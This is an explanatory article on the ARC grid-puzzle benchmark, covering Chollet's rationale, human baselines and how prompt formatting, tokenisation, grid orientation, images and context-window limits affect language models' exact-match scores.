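# Few-shot rule induction on ARC grid puzzles by open-weight language models, and what exact-match accuracy shows

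## What is an ARC grid puzzle, and what does it ask of a model?

The Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC) is a collection of visual puzzles that test whether a person or program can work out an unfamiliar rule from a handful of examples. François Chollet introduced it in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) while working at Google, and the ARC Prize Foundation, a nonprofit, now runs competitions on it. It is unrelated to the set of science questions that AI researchers also call ARC. Much of the research on the puzzles tests large language models, which are programs trained on large amounts of text to predict how a text continues. Some of these models are open-weight, meaning that anyone can download their trained parameters and run them. Outside researchers can therefore repeat a test on them, change the prompt or settings, and look at every wrong answer.

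Each puzzle has a few demonstration pairs and at least one test input. A demonstration pair is an input grid and its correct output grid, and the same hidden rule turns input into output in every pair. The test input is a new grid, and the solver must build the output that the rule gives for it. Chollet's original puzzles have 3.3 demonstration pairs on average and usually one test input, occasionally two or three. Grids range from 1 by 1 to 30 by 30 cells, with a median of about 9 by 10. Each cell holds one of ten symbols, stored as the digits 0 to 9 and shown to people as colours. The solver must work out the output's height and width as well as the symbol in each cell.

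### A small puzzle, worked through

Here is an invented puzzle, smaller than most real ones. The digit 0 stands for the black background and the other digits for colours.

```
Pair 1                 Pair 2                 Test input

0 3 0      0 0 0       2 0 2      0 0 0       4 0 0
0 0 0  ->  0 0 0       0 0 0  ->  0 0 0       0 0 6
0 0 0      0 3 0       0 0 0      2 0 2       0 0 0
```

In both pairs, the coloured cells start in the top row and end in the bottom row, in the same columns. Most people would probably say that each coloured cell falls down its column to the bottom row. Under this rule, the 4 in the test input drops two rows and the 6 drops one.

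But flipping the whole grid upside down also produces both demonstration outputs exactly. On the test input, this second rule moves the 4 to the bottom row and leaves the 6 where it was, because the flip doesn't move the middle row of a three-row grid.

```
If cells fall          If the grid flips

0 0 0                  0 0 0
0 0 0                  0 0 6
4 0 6                  4 0 0
```

The two answers agree on seven of the nine cells, but if one is recorded as correct, the other scores zero. A third rule, "move everything down two rows", also fits the pairs, and it would push the 6 off the grid.

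Another demonstration, showing a coloured cell going from the middle row to the bottom row, would rule out both the flip and the two-row move. It would still leave open what happens when two coloured cells share a column, where they might stack up or the upper one might replace the lower. A few examples never determine a single rule, so a solver also needs expectations about which rules are likely, and these must roughly match those of the person who wrote the puzzle. Rule induction here means inferring the hidden rule from a few pairs with the help of such expectations. Choosing the simplest rule that fits helps, but Chollet thought the simplest program that reproduces the demonstrations would often fail on the test input.

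### Chollet's argument

Chollet built the corpus because he thought AI researchers were measuring the wrong thing. They mostly compared machines with people at particular tasks, such as chess or video games. Skill at chess is decent evidence of intelligence in a person, because people learn the game using abilities that also serve for many other things. The inference fails for machines because developers can build knowledge of the game into the program, or give it practically unlimited practice data, and so raise its skill as far as they like.

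He therefore defined intelligence as the efficiency with which a system turns prior knowledge and experience into skill at tasks it has not met before. His formula uses algorithmic information theory, which measures information by the length of the shortest program that produces it. In outline, each task contributes to a system's intelligence according to this ratio:

generalization difficulty ÷ (priors + experience)

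Generalization difficulty is how much the test situations differ from what the system's experience has prepared it for, and the formula averages the contributions over a chosen range of tasks. If two systems reach the same skill after the same amount of experience, the one that started with less prior knowledge counts as more intelligent. Chollet added that comparisons are fair only between systems that can learn the same tasks and start with similar priors.

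ARC is his attempt to build a test along these lines. The experience is the few demonstration pairs, which are the same for every solver, and the skill is the rule. *PotARCin* (2026), a study of whether solvers can reuse the rules they infer, uses "skill acquisition" to mean inference within one puzzle, not training over a longer period. The evaluation puzzles must also be new to the solver and to its developers, because a developer who had seen them could solve them and write the answers into the program.

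To keep priors comparable, Chollet listed the ones the puzzles assume, which he took from Core Knowledge, a theory in developmental psychology about what humans understand innately. The first group concerns objects: cells that touch or share a colour form an object, objects persist when noise or another object covers part of them, and objects affect each other by contact. The second is the idea that a change can have a goal, such as a line reaching a target. The third is counting and comparing small numbers, up to about ten, and the fourth is basic geometry, including symmetry, rotation, scaling, and being inside or outside a boundary. The puzzles require no language and no facts about the world. The falling rule above uses the first group, since it treats a coloured cell as an object that keeps its identity while it moves.

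Chollet himself listed weaknesses in the design. He had no measure of how much generalization each puzzle demands, and no evidence that a good score predicts anything outside the test. Because there are only 1,000 puzzles, and some probably overlap in concept, solvers might find shortcuts. He also thought the all-or-nothing scoring was too coarse.

An ARC score also departs from the definition because it is simply the fraction of puzzles solved, with no adjustment for what the solver knew beforehand. This may matter little when comparing two adults, but it matters a good deal for a language model, which has processed an enormous amount of text, some of it about puzzles and grids, before it receives its first demonstration pair.

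Other critics object to treating the puzzles as a measure of intelligence in general. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) argues that a definition tied so closely to one class of abstraction puzzle risks measuring only aptitude at that class. In *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a dialogue about Chollet's definition, one speaker accepts efficient skill acquisition as a manifestation of intelligence but doubts that the everyday notion reduces to it. Both objections seem fair, but they don't refute the narrower claim that a solver who meets a really new puzzle cannot look up the answer and has to work it out from the pairs.

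### The puzzle sets

ARC has two editions of static puzzles, both in the same grid format. The foundation calls the 2019 collection ARC-AGI-1 and released its successor, ARC-AGI-2, in March 2025. ARC-AGI-3, from 2026, consists of interactive games instead.

| Set | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 | Who sees the puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public training | 400 | 1,000 | Everyone |
| Public evaluation | 400 | 120 | Everyone |
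| Semi-private | 100 | 120 | Unpublished, but the foundation sends them to outside services when it tests closed models |
| Private | 100 | 120 | Unpublished; the foundation uses them for final competition rankings |

*ARC-AGI-2* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2025) gave several reasons for a second edition of the benchmark. The best single entry to the first competition, in 2020, solved only 20% of the private puzzles, but a later analysis found that 49% of them had been solved by at least one team, mostly through brute-force search over possible programs. Four competitions had also used the same 100 private puzzles and given out an estimated 10,000 scores on them, each of which revealed a little information about the puzzles. The puzzles were also rather simple. Most of them take only one or two reasoning steps, according to *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), a survey of the field.

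An ARC-AGI-2 puzzle typically combines several rules. A solver may have to crop the grid to a frame, rescale the objects and then fit each one into a hole of matching shape. In some puzzles each step depends on the result of the previous one, and in others a shape is a symbol whose meaning the solver must infer from the demonstrations.

Researchers have generally found the public evaluation set of ARC-AGI-1 easier than its private set, so scores on the two are not directly comparable. For ARC-AGI-2, Chollet and colleagues sorted the puzzles into public, semi-private and private evaluation sets whose average human accuracy differs by no more than one percentage point. They did not calibrate the training set this way, and it contains many easy puzzles.

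### How well people do

The most thorough data on human performance on the first edition come from *H-ARC* (LeGris, Vong and colleagues, 2024). They recruited 1,729 people through an online crowd-work site and gave most of them five puzzles, drawn at random from either the 400 training or the 400 evaluation puzzles. Participants painted their answers in a grid editor, had no time limit, and learned after each attempt only whether it was right.

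On the evaluation puzzles, people's average accuracy was 47.8% on the first attempt, 60.2% within two and 64.2% within three. On the easier training puzzles, the figures were 59.9%, 72.6% and 76.2%. These averages are uncertain because quite a few participants quit early. The three-attempt figure for evaluation puzzles would be 55.9% if every abandoned puzzle counted as a failure and 68.9% if every one counted as a success. About a third of those who worked on evaluation puzzles solved everything they tried, while a sixth solved nothing. Although only about ten people tried each puzzle, for 790 of the 800 puzzles at least one participant found the answer.

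These averages are well below the 98% that people often quote as the human score on ARC-AGI-1. That figure comes from only two people, who scored 97% and 98% on the private puzzles, according to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), the foundation's technical report on its 2025 competition. It is a fair estimate of what a capable, motivated person can do, but a poor estimate of typical performance.

The 100% human score often quoted for ARC-AGI-2 means that at least two people succeeded on each puzzle, out of the two to ten who tried it. The forum post *ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed (updated)* points out that a tester who solved only one of a puzzle's several test inputs counted as succeeding. Chollet and colleagues tested paid volunteers in person, and 66% of all their attempts at a test input succeeded, or 75% when the results are grouped by puzzle.

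People take longer to solve ARC-AGI-2 puzzles than ARC-AGI-1 puzzles, though how much longer depends on the study. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reports about 30 seconds for an average ARC-AGI-1 puzzle and 300 seconds for an ARC-AGI-2 puzzle. But participants in a study by LeGris and colleagues took more than six minutes per attempt on the ARC-AGI-1 evaluation puzzles, perhaps because their time included painting the grid by hand.

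### What the model has to do

A language model usually receives the puzzle as text. In few-shot prompting, the evaluator writes the demonstration pairs into the prompt, adds the test input and asks for the matching output. The model's parameters do not change, so anything it learns about the rule comes from the prompt. Most of these models are decoder-only: they read a sequence of tokens (units of text, often a word or part of one) and extend it one token at a time. They therefore write the answer grid as a string of digits, choosing each digit before writing the next.

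Models also differ in their training. A base model has learned only to continue text. Developers usually train it further to follow instructions, and a reasoning model has had additional training to write out a long chain of intermediate text before it answers. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* uses the term "base LLMs" differently, for general-purpose models that answer in one go without extended reasoning. Many of those have been trained to follow instructions, so they are not base models in the sense used here.

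The standard scoring rule is exact match, which counts an answer only if the grid has the right size and every cell is correct. A grid with one wrong cell out of 900 scores the same as a blank answer. Chollet allowed three attempts per test input to make up for slightly ambiguous puzzles and mistakes in filling in the grid. The ARC Prize competitions allow two. With more than one attempt, a solver unsure between two rules, such as falling and flipping, can submit an answer for each. This is one reason why scores from one, two and three attempts are not directly comparable.

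By November 2026, the strongest closed models, which are available only through their developers' products or services, scored close to the maximum on both static editions. ARC Prize lists OpenAI's GPT-6.2, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 all at 98.5% on ARC-AGI-1, and between 93.8% and 95.8% on ARC-AGI-2.

Weaker models' scores still vary widely on the older ARC-AGI-1 puzzles. In the same table, NVIDIA's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL scored 22.7% in October 2026.

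Systems built on open-weight models have also improved quickly. The best entry in the 2025 competition solved 24% of the private ARC-AGI-2 puzzles. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) reports 87.22% on the public leaderboard of the 2026 competition, using the open-weight Qwen3.8-Flash-Next with a limit of four graphics processors and twelve hours. The system runs several copies of the model as agents, which write programs for the rule, test them and revise one another's candidates. Few-shot prompting gives a model far less help, since it receives only the example pairs and the test input as one text and must write the output grid.

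## How does a language model read a grid and write an answer?

Evaluators usually turn an ARC puzzle into text by writing each cell's colour as a digit and putting each row of the grid on its own line, which is called serialisation. They do this for every demonstration input and output, put a label such as "Input 1" before each grid, and place the test input last. The model then continues the text, and a short program extracts the answer grid from the model's output.

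Small choices in how a model reads the grid and writes its answer can change its score considerably, and some have made models look worse at rule induction than they were.

### Colours as digits

The digits are only names for colours, which have no order, but a model can pick up on the order of the digits. Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025), in *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, asked reasoning models to write down the rule behind each puzzle along with the output grid. In one puzzle, the intended rule was to remove the top and bottom objects. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro instead ranked the shapes by size, broke ties by colour number, and removed the first two. This rule fits the demonstrations but gave the wrong output, and a person looking at coloured squares would have no reason to think of it.

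Evaluators can use colour names instead of digits, though this doesn't seem to help much. Xu, Li and colleagues (2023) tried several encodings on 50 easy ARC puzzles in *LLMs and the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus*. OpenAI's GPT-4 solved 11 with digits separated by vertical bars, 12 with colour names separated by commas, and 8 with colour names separated by bars. Differences this small could easily be due to chance.

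*Modality-Driven Search with Holistic Trace Judging for ARC-AGI-2* (2026) compares nine formats using recent closed models. Plain comma-separated values worked best, and a poor choice of format typically lowered performance by about 10%. Compact formats, such as listing only the coloured cells by their coordinates, did much worse. The paper attributes this to models having difficulty producing such formats.

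### One token per cell

A tokeniser splits text into tokens before the model processes it. Many tokenisers merge characters that often occur together, which is harmless in ordinary prose but can obscure a grid's layout by putting several cells in one token.

*Large Language Models as General Pattern Machines* (Mirchandani, Xia and colleagues, 2023) describes the problem that arises when a tokeniser merges neighbouring cells. Some tokenisers, for example, turn four cells written as "8686" into two tokens, "86" and "86". Suppose the rule is to swap neighbouring cells, so that 8 6 8 6 becomes 6 8 6 8. When each cell has its own token, the demonstration shows the same two tokens changing places. When the digits are merged, it shows the token "86" turning into "68", a separate vocabulary entry. The model could infer from this that "79" should turn into "97" only if it had learned in training which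 digits each token contains.

Merging also hides movement. A tokeniser that groups digits in pairs splits the row 0 0 8 6 8 6 into "00", "86", "86". If the object 8 6 8 6 moves one cell to the left, the row becomes 0 8 6 8 6 0 and the tokens become "08", "68", "60". The two rows have no token in common, even though the object has kept its shape.

BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests for language models, includes ARC and writes the cells as neighbouring characters. Many models scored at or near zero on it, and Mirchandani and colleagues blamed the formatting. When they kept the digits apart, text-davinci-003, an OpenAI model from 2022, solved 85 of the 800 public ARC puzzles. That is well above zero but still low, so formatting can't have been the only problem.

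Xu and colleagues also found that GPT-4 did better with separators between the digits, solving 11 of their 50 puzzles with them and 5 without. But GPT-4 can still solve some puzzles when digits are merged. Bober-Irizar and Banerjee (2024), in *Neural networks for abstraction and reasoning*, found no way to force its tokeniser to give each cell its own token, yet it solved 59 of the 400 public training puzzles at the first attempt. LLaMA-65B, an open-weight model from Meta, solved 18 with one token per cell.

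The right way to format a grid depends on the model's tokeniser. Bober-Irizar and Banerjee wrote grids without spaces for LLaMA, whose tokeniser splits numbers into single digits. For older OpenAI models they put a space before every digit, because those models' vocabulary has a single token for a space followed by a digit. An evaluator can also bypass the tokeniser and feed the model token numbers directly, as Mirchandani and colleagues suggested. *Multi-Perspective Transformers in ARC-AGI-2 Challenge* (2026) describes a system of this sort, which uses its own dictionary to assign each colour a number. Models can still solve some puzzles when arbitrary tokens replace the digits.

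### A complete prompt

Here is the falling puzzle from the previous section as a prompt for a base model. The layout follows Bober-Irizar and Banerjee's, but the wording is different.

```
One hidden rule turns each input grid below into its output grid.
The rule is the same every time.

Input 1:
0 3 0
0 0 0
0 0 0
Output 1:
0 0 0
0 0 0
0 3 0

Input 2:
2 0 2
0 0 0
0 0 0
Output 2:
0 0 0
0 0 0
2 0 2

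Input 3:
4 0 0
0 0 6
0 0 0
Output 3:
```

A base model continues text, and the most natural continuation here is a third output grid. After writing that grid, the model may go on to write "Input 4:" and make up another puzzle, so the evaluator has to cut the text off after the first complete grid.

Developers train chat models on conversations, in which special markers show where each message begins and ends. A system message usually comes first and gives general instructions. Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues (2026), in *ConceptARC at Scale*, used this form to test open-weight reasoning models. Their system message asks for the answer and nothing else, and a single user message contains the whole puzzle, with each row in square brackets. For the falling puzzle, the system message might read "You solve grid puzzles. Reply with the output grid only." The user message would then be:

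```
Let's try to complete the pattern:

input 1: [0 3 0] [0 0 0] [0 0 0]
output 1: [0 0 0] [0 0 0] [0 3 0]
input 2: [2 0 2] [0 0 0] [0 0 0]
output 2: [0 0 0] [0 0 0] [2 0 2]
input 3: [4 0 0] [0 0 6] [0 0 0]
```

After this message, the chat software adds the marker that opens the model's reply.

Bober-Irizar and Banerjee instead spread the puzzle over several messages. They sent each demonstration input as a user message and presented its output as the model's earlier reply. By the time the test input arrived, the conversation already contained two or three correct answers in the right format, and the model only had to continue in the same way.

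### Rows, columns and objects

Writing a grid row by row keeps horizontal neighbours together but separates vertical neighbours. If each cell and each line break takes one token, then in a grid *w* cells wide, the cell directly below another comes *w* + 1 tokens later. That distance is 4 tokens in the falling puzzle and 31 in a grid 30 cells wide. A horizontal bar of three cells is therefore three consecutive tokens, while the three tokens of a vertical bar are separated by background cells and line breaks.

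Nearly all current language models are transformers, which can draw on any earlier token, however far back. But the model has to work out which earlier token lies directly above the current one, and the distance to that token changes with the width of the grid. If a puzzle has inputs 10 cells wide and outputs 5 cells wide, the distance is 11 tokens in the inputs and 6 in the outputs.

Xu and colleagues tested how much this matters by rotating puzzles with horizontal objects 90 degrees. To a person, the two versions are practically the same puzzle. On cell-filling tasks, GPT-4 solved 46 of 50 horizontal puzzles and 1 of 50 vertical ones. On tasks that involve piling objects up, it solved 32 horizontal and 0 vertical, and on tasks that involve moving them, 12 and 0. Two sizes of LLaMA-2, an open-weight family, solved none in either orientation.

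Weaker models may fail even earlier, at reading the grid. In *Understanding LLMs' Fluid Intelligence Deficiency*, Wu, Yu and colleagues (2025) asked models basic questions about single grids. Llama-3-8B, a small open-weight model, gave the grid's size correctly 63% of the time but swapped its rows and columns correctly only 4% of the time. GPT-4o, a closed model, scored 100% and 91% on the same tasks. A model that can't rewrite columns as rows will probably struggle with any rule that involves columns, even if it could infer the rule.

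Grid size also affects accuracy. GPT-4o's accuracy on puzzles that move an object rose from 13% to 28% when Wu and colleagues used smaller grids. In *A Systematic Study of Small Language Models on Abstract Reasoning Tasks*, Nishat, Lehmann and colleagues (2026) trained small models on grid puzzles. The models' accuracy fell sharply when the test grids were on a different scale from the training grids, even though the rules were the same.

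One remedy is to give the model the same puzzle in several orientations and then undo the rotation or transposition in its answer. Transposing a grid turns its columns into rows, so an upright bar becomes a run of adjacent tokens. LLaMA-65B solved 37 of the 400 training puzzles when given the original, a transposed copy and a rotated copy, up from 18 with the original alone, but it also had three guesses instead of one. *Multi-Perspective Transformers in ARC-AGI-2 Challenge* describes a method that typically makes 40 to 80 versions of each puzzle by rotating, reflecting and recolouring it.

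Another remedy is to describe the objects in a grid instead of listing its cells. For the test input of the falling puzzle, a description might read "one cell of colour 4 at row 1, column 1; one cell of colour 6 at row 2, column 3". Xu and colleagues used an existing ARC solver called ARGA to find the objects and wrote them out as structured lists. With these lists, GPT-4 solved 23 of the 50 easy puzzles, compared with at most 13 from plain grids. Its score on the vertical filling puzzles rose from 1 of 50 to 49, which is good evidence that orientation had been the obstacle there. On the easy puzzles, LLaMA-2-70B improved from 2 of 50 to 7, and the 13-billion-parameter version from 0 to 6.

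These gains probably overstate what object descriptions would do in general. ARGA could already solve all 50 puzzles by itself, and for each puzzle the researchers divided the grid in the way that suited ARGA best, so a program had done part of the work before the model started. On all 400 training puzzles, GPT-4 improved only from 81 to 97.

No one format is best for every rule. When Wu and colleagues switched to describing grids in ordinary language with coordinates, GPT-4o's accuracy on puzzles that move an object rose from 13% to 53%, and Llama-3-8B's from 1% to 12%. But on puzzles that require filling in an enclosed region, GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 96% to 72%, and Llama-3-8B's from 63% to 10%.

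How a grid is described in text still matters with newer models and puzzles. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) deals with the interactive games of ARC-AGI-3, where the solver first has to understand what is on the screen. A text listing every cell scored 3 out of 28 against an answer key. Text that included a guess at each object's role in the game and a way to check that guess scored 20, and adding computed relations between objects raised this to 25. In Xu and colleagues' study, by contrast, adding relations to the object lists lowered GPT-4's score on the 50 puzzles from 23 to 16.

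### Pictures instead of text

Showing a model an ARC puzzle as a picture, the way people see it, has worked very badly for the models that researchers have compared directly. Mitchell, Palmarini and Moskvichev (2023), in *Comparing Humans, GPT-4, and GPT-4V On Abstraction and Reasoning Tasks*, reported that the version of GPT-4 that accepts images did substantially worse than the text-only version. Three other studies give figures for the same kind of comparison, and in each the model wrote its answer as text.

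| Study | Model | Test | Grids as text | Grids as images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues | GPT-4 and GPT-4V | 50 easy ARC puzzles | 26% | 4% |
| Wu and colleagues | GPT-4o | 100 ARC training puzzles | 19% | 1% |
| Beger and colleagues | o3 | ConceptARC | 77.1% | 5.6% |
| Beger and colleagues | Gemini 2.5 Pro | ConceptARC | 66.0% | 4.2% |
| Beger and colleagues | Claude Sonnet 4 | ConceptARC | 60.2% | 5.2% |

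ConceptARC is a set of simpler ARC-format puzzles, each built around one concept such as "inside and outside". People, who saw the puzzles as images, scored 73.0%.

The models seem to lose the exact cell layout when they process an image. Beger and colleagues found that the models often got the grid size wrong. When the researchers let OpenAI's o3 run Python code, it used image-processing software to recover some of the layout, and its score on images rose from 5.6% to 29.2%. Code made almost no difference to its score on text. The models also described the intended rule fairly often even when their grid was wrong, so some failures came after the model had found the rule.

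Giving a model both text and images doesn't necessarily help, either. GPT-4o solved 16 of Wu and colleagues' 100 puzzles with both, against 19 with text alone. *Think Visually, Reason Textually* (2025) also reports that replacing text with images lowers accuracy, but it argues for combining them more carefully, because images show overall patterns such as symmetry clearly while text gives the exact value of each cell. All the figures in the table come from models released between 2023 and 2025, and newer ones may read images better.

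### Learning from the prompt

In-context learning is learning from the prompt alone, with the parameters unchanged. The model doesn't retain what it infers about the rule this way, so it starts over if it gets the same puzzle in a new conversation. In ordinary training, a developer adjusts the parameters and the change persists.

Mondorf and colleagues looked for traces of this process inside open-weight models. They generated 1,600 new puzzles and recorded each model's internal activations at the end of the third demonstration pair, after the model had processed all the examples but not the test input. They then checked whether puzzles that call for the same operation, such as recolouring or moving an object, produced similar activations. They measured the probability that a puzzle's activations are closer to those of a puzzle with the same operation than to those of a puzzle with a different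 one. Chance would give 50%.

The figure for Alibaba's Qwen3.5-27B rose from 61.6% at the start of the network to a peak of 73.4% at layer 39. The early layers mainly grouped puzzles by the layout of their grids. Puzzles with the same operation might look alike, so the researchers repeated the comparison using only visually similar puzzles. The peak fell only slightly, to 71.6%, while a measure based on visual features alone reached about 60%.

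The model therefore seems to represent something about the operation before it reaches the test input. This is less than the full rule, since "move an object" doesn't specify which object or how far. The researchers also did not alter the activations to see whether the answers changed, so the model may not use this information when it writes the grid.

### Writing the answer

A decoder-only model has no separate stage at which it settles on a whole grid. At each step it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, the software picks one, and the model repeats the process with that token added to the text. The probability of a complete answer is the product of the steps:

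P(grid) = P(token 1) × P(token 2, given token 1) × P(token 3, given tokens 1 and 2) × …

Each factor also depends on the prompt. Bober-Irizar and Banerjee always took the most probable token, while evaluators of reasoning models usually draw a token at random according to the probabilities.

In the falling puzzle, the falling rule gives 0 0 0, 0 0 0, 4 0 6, and the upside-down flip gives 0 0 0, 0 0 6, 4 0 0. The first five cells are identical, but at the sixth the model must write 0 or 6, and a 6 rules out falling. If it writes 0, that rules out the flip, but "move everything down two rows" is still possible until the last cell. A model that writes the grid directly therefore chooses between rules partway through its answer, and it can't change earlier cells.

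The order in which a model writes the cells can also affect its accuracy. Wu and colleagues gave models puzzles in which the output is the input with its mirror image attached to one side. GPT-4o solved 28% when the mirror image went on the right and 13% when it went on the left. With the image on the right, the model first copies the original row and then reverses that copy. With the image on the left, it has to write the reversed cells first, which is harder, though it can still read the original row in the prompt.

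A reasoning model can avoid some of this by writing intermediate text before the grid. It can write down a rule, such as coloured cells falling to the bottom row, apply it to both demonstration inputs, and compare the results with the demonstration outputs. If they don't match, it can try another rule. It can also list the objects in a grid or work out the cells in any order before writing the final answer. Checking against the demonstrations can't settle every case, since falling and flipping both pass, but the model can at least list both rules and consider which one the puzzle's author is more likely to have meant.

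Asking an ordinary model to reason step by step is different from training it to do so. Galanti and Baron (2024), in *Intelligence Analysis of Language Models*, tested four open-weight models on the same 50 easy puzzles that Xu and colleagues used. None solved more than 2, with or without a worked example of step-by-step reasoning in the prompt. The first reasoning models weren't obviously better than ordinary ones. On 50 puzzles, Wu and colleagues found that OpenAI's reasoning model o1-preview solved 18% and GPT-4o, an ordinary model, solved 16%. By 2025, Beger and colleagues found that o3 scored 68.3% on ConceptARC at low reasoning effort and 77.1% at medium effort. The extra reasoning may explain the higher score at medium effort, though they ran each setting only once.

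The last step is to extract the grid from the reply. Nishat and colleagues had the model put its answer between tags, and Beger and colleagues asked for a structured data format with separate fields for the rule and the grid. They counted an answer as wrong if it didn't follow the requested format, and a small share of replies had rows of unequal length or cells that weren't whole numbers. Mondorf and colleagues were more lenient. Their program accepts spaces or commas between cells and takes the last valid set of bracketed rows in the reply. This is sensible because a model may write out a demonstration grid or a failed attempt before its answer, and a program that took the first grid could score one of those instead.

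## Which puzzles are left out or cut off for lack of room?

A language model's context window is the maximum number of tokens it can handle at once, counting both the prompt and its answer. Many language models that researchers tested on ARC in 2023 had windows of about 2,000 tokens, too small for the larger puzzles, so evaluators left those out. Windows have since grown, but reasoning models write so much before answering that evaluators limit the length of their replies, and some replies are cut off before the grid appears. In both cases, the score depends on how the evaluator counts the unanswered puzzles.

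### Counting the tokens

Suppose each cell takes one token and so does the line break at the end of each row. A grid with *h* rows and *w* columns then costs *h*(*w* + 1) tokens. A puzzle with three demonstration pairs, a test input and an answer contains eight grids, and the window has to hold them all. If the grids are all square, the totals are:

| Side of each grid | Tokens per grid | Tokens for eight grids |
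|---|---|---|
| 3 | 12 | 96 |
| 10 | 110 | 880 |
| 15 | 240 | 1,920 |
| 16 | 272 | 2,176 |
| 20 | 420 | 3,360 |
| 30 | 930 | 7,440 |

A 2,048-token window can therefore hold a puzzle with 15×15 grids, leaving 128 tokens for the instructions and labels, but not a puzzle with 16×16 grids.

These numbers depend on the format. If each space between digits takes a token, a row of *w* cells uses 2*w* tokens, and a 30 by 30 grid uses 1,800 instead of 930. The largest square grids that fit in 2,048 tokens are then 11 by 11. Merging several digits into one token saves room but causes the problems described in the previous section.

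Real puzzles are often longer than 2,048 tokens. Nguyen and Trinh (2026), in *Rules, Traces and Routing Statistics*, counted the tokens in ARC-AGI-2 puzzles using a format with one token per cell and one per line break. The median was 1,130 tokens for the training puzzles and 3,068 for the public evaluation puzzles, and the longest evaluation puzzle took 9,702. The evaluation median is close to the formula's estimate. The median input grid in that set has 361 cells, as many as a 19 by 19 grid, and eight grids of that size take 3,040 tokens. By these counts, more than half of the training puzzles fit in a 2,048-token window, but fewer than half of the evaluation puzzles do.

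### What evaluators leave out

Bober-Irizar and Banerjee attempted only the puzzles that fit in 2,048 tokens, the context window of most of the models they tested. They still calculated each score out of all 400 puzzles in the set, so a skipped puzzle counted as a failure. They did not report how many they skipped.

Tan and Motani (2023), in *Large Language Model (LLM) as a System of Multiple Expert Agents*, left out far more puzzles. They had GPT-4 write programs for ARC training puzzles, and kept only the 111 of 400 whose descriptions fit in 3,000 tokens. GPT-4's context window was 8,000 tokens at the time, and they needed the rest for instructions and feedback on failed programs. The descriptions were long because they gave each puzzle both as full grids and as lists of objects.

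GPT-4 solved 50 of the 111 puzzles, or 45%. Tan and Motani called this remarkable compared with the record of 30.5% at the time, though they noted that the record was on the hidden test puzzles. Nobody measured GPT-4's accuracy on all 400 training puzzles with this method. It could be anywhere from 12.5% (50 of 400), if GPT-4 would have failed all 289 longer puzzles, to 85%, if it would have solved them all.

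Another option is to keep the puzzle and drop some of its demonstration pairs. Nguyen and Trinh did this with a small open-weight model that they retrained briefly on each puzzle. Its context window, between 8,192 and 13,312 tokens depending on the graphics processor, determined how many pairs fitted in the prompt. This keeps every puzzle in the test, but the model may lose the pair that rules out a wrong answer.

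At these window sizes, dropping pairs probably matters little. Three runs with an 8,192-token window averaged 29.1% on the semi-private ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, and one run with a 12,288-token window scored 28.5%. The two setups also used different software, but there is no sign that the larger window helped.

### One solved count, two accuracies

Suppose a test has 100 puzzles, 60 small and 40 large. Model A has a small context window and can attempt only the small ones. It solves 24, so its accuracy is 24% if the evaluator divides by all 100 puzzles and 40% if the evaluator divides by the 60 it attempted.

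Model B has a larger window and attempts everything. It solves 27 of the small puzzles and 6 of the large ones.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Small puzzles solved | 24 of 60 | 27 of 60 |
| Large puzzles solved | None attempted | 6 of 40 |
| Accuracy over all 100 puzzles | 24% | 33% |
| Accuracy over puzzles attempted | 40% | 33% |
| Accuracy over the 60 puzzles both attempted | 40% | 45% |

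Model B did better on the small puzzles and also solved some large ones, but its accuracy over attempted puzzles is lower than model A's because only model B attempted the large puzzles, which are harder for it. Dividing by all 100 puzzles ranks the models correctly here, but it exaggerates the gap in their ability to infer rules, since model A scores zero on 40 puzzles it was not given.

Comparing models with different context windows requires a common subset of puzzles that fit every model. The evaluator has to check each puzzle with each model's own tokeniser, since 2,048 tokens may hold many more cells for a model that merges digits than for one that doesn't. This comparison covers only small puzzles. A score over the full set is still useful for judging what each model can do in practice.

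### Is the loss slight?

Bober-Irizar and Banerjee argued that skipping long puzzles probably lowered their scores only slightly, because the largest puzzles are very hard for language models. This is probably right for the models they tested. GPT-4 solved 85 of the 400 training puzzles with three guesses. If they had skipped 100 puzzles and GPT-4 could have solved 5 of them, including those puzzles would have raised its score only from 21% to 22.5%.

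*LLMs struggle with perception, not reasoning, in ARC-AGI*, which Bober-Irizar later published under the name anokas, supports this. He sorted 400 public puzzles by the total number of cells in their demonstration grids and compared how often each model solved puzzles of each size. Most of the puzzles had around 1,024 cells. Models before OpenAI's o3, and especially those before o1, struggled with puzzles of more than about 512 cells. A puzzle with six 9 by 9 demonstration grids has 486 cells in those grids and would take about 720 tokens in total, so these models were failing long before they ran out of room.

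But the loss is slight only because the models were bad at long inputs, which is separate from whether the rules were hard. In data from the study by LeGris and colleagues, people's solve rates on the same puzzles did not depend on size. A length filter therefore removes puzzles that are no harder for people and keeps the ones that suit a language model best. The resulting score is little evidence of how well the model infers rules on larger grids.

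He also tested the effect of size directly by duplicating every row and column in 39 puzzles that o1-mini, a small OpenAI reasoning model, had solved on the first try. The rule stays much the same, but each grid has four times as many cells. A puzzle with eight 10 by 10 grids, for example, goes from 880 tokens to 3,360, well past a 2,048-token limit. The model solved only 8 of the 39 enlarged puzzles.

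Some of this drop is probably chance. o1-mini had solved 57 puzzles in an earlier test by ARC Prize, and it solved only 39 of them (68%) again even with the puzzles unchanged. But it solved only 8 of those 39 (21%) with larger grids, so size probably accounts for most of the drop. The test doesn't show whether the model failed to find the rule in the larger grids or found it and made mistakes in writing the answer.

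Counting puzzles longer than 2,048 tokens as failures would greatly lower the scores of today's stronger models. ARC Prize's *Results* page lists DeepSeek V4.1 Flash at 78.1% on ARC-AGI-2 in October 2026. If the semi-private puzzles are about as long as the public evaluation ones, fewer than half would fit within that limit, so the model could not score above 50%, a drop of at least 28 percentage points.

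### When the reply runs out of room

The answer grid takes at most 930 tokens at one token per cell, but the text a reasoning model writes before it can run to tens of thousands. Evaluators therefore set an output cap, which limits how many tokens the model may write for one answer. If the model reaches the cap while still reasoning, there is no grid to score and the evaluator records a failure.

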